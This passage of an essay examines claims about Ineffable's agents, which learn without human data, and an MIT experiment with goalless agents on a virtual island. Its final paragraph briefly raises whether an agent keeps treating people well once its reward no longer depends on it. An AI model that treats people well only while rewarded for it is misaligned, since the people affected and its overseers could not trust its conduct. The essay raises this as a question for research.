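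Very little is known yet about how these companies' agents behave. When Ineffable announced in June that it would use Google's computers, Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, noted that Ineffable had no product. Huang and Lin write that Silver is proving that agents can develop non-human strategies, but their example is AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, which they credit with "somewhat non-human mannerisms". When AlphaGo Zero's play was measured, it agreed a good deal with that of human professionals. Huang and Lin are also investors with an interest in the company's success.

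In a recent MIT experiment, 13 AI agents explored a virtual island for 30 hours without being given a goal, according to Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026). The agents began to play by themselves, found strategies the researchers had not expected and later did better at some practical tasks. Exploring without a goal is easily confused with learning without human data. An agent can do the first after learning from human data, so unexpected strategies don't show that its behaviour owes nothing to people.

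Much about Ineffable's agents will depend on the world in which they learn. Huang and Lin say only that it will be "built to teach" the system. An agent that meets nothing but opponents and problems to solve will have as little reason as AlphaZero to take anyone else into account. If the world contains partners, bystanders and people who can object, the agent's reward could depend on how it treats them, and researchers could see whether it still treats them well when its reward no longer depends on doing so.
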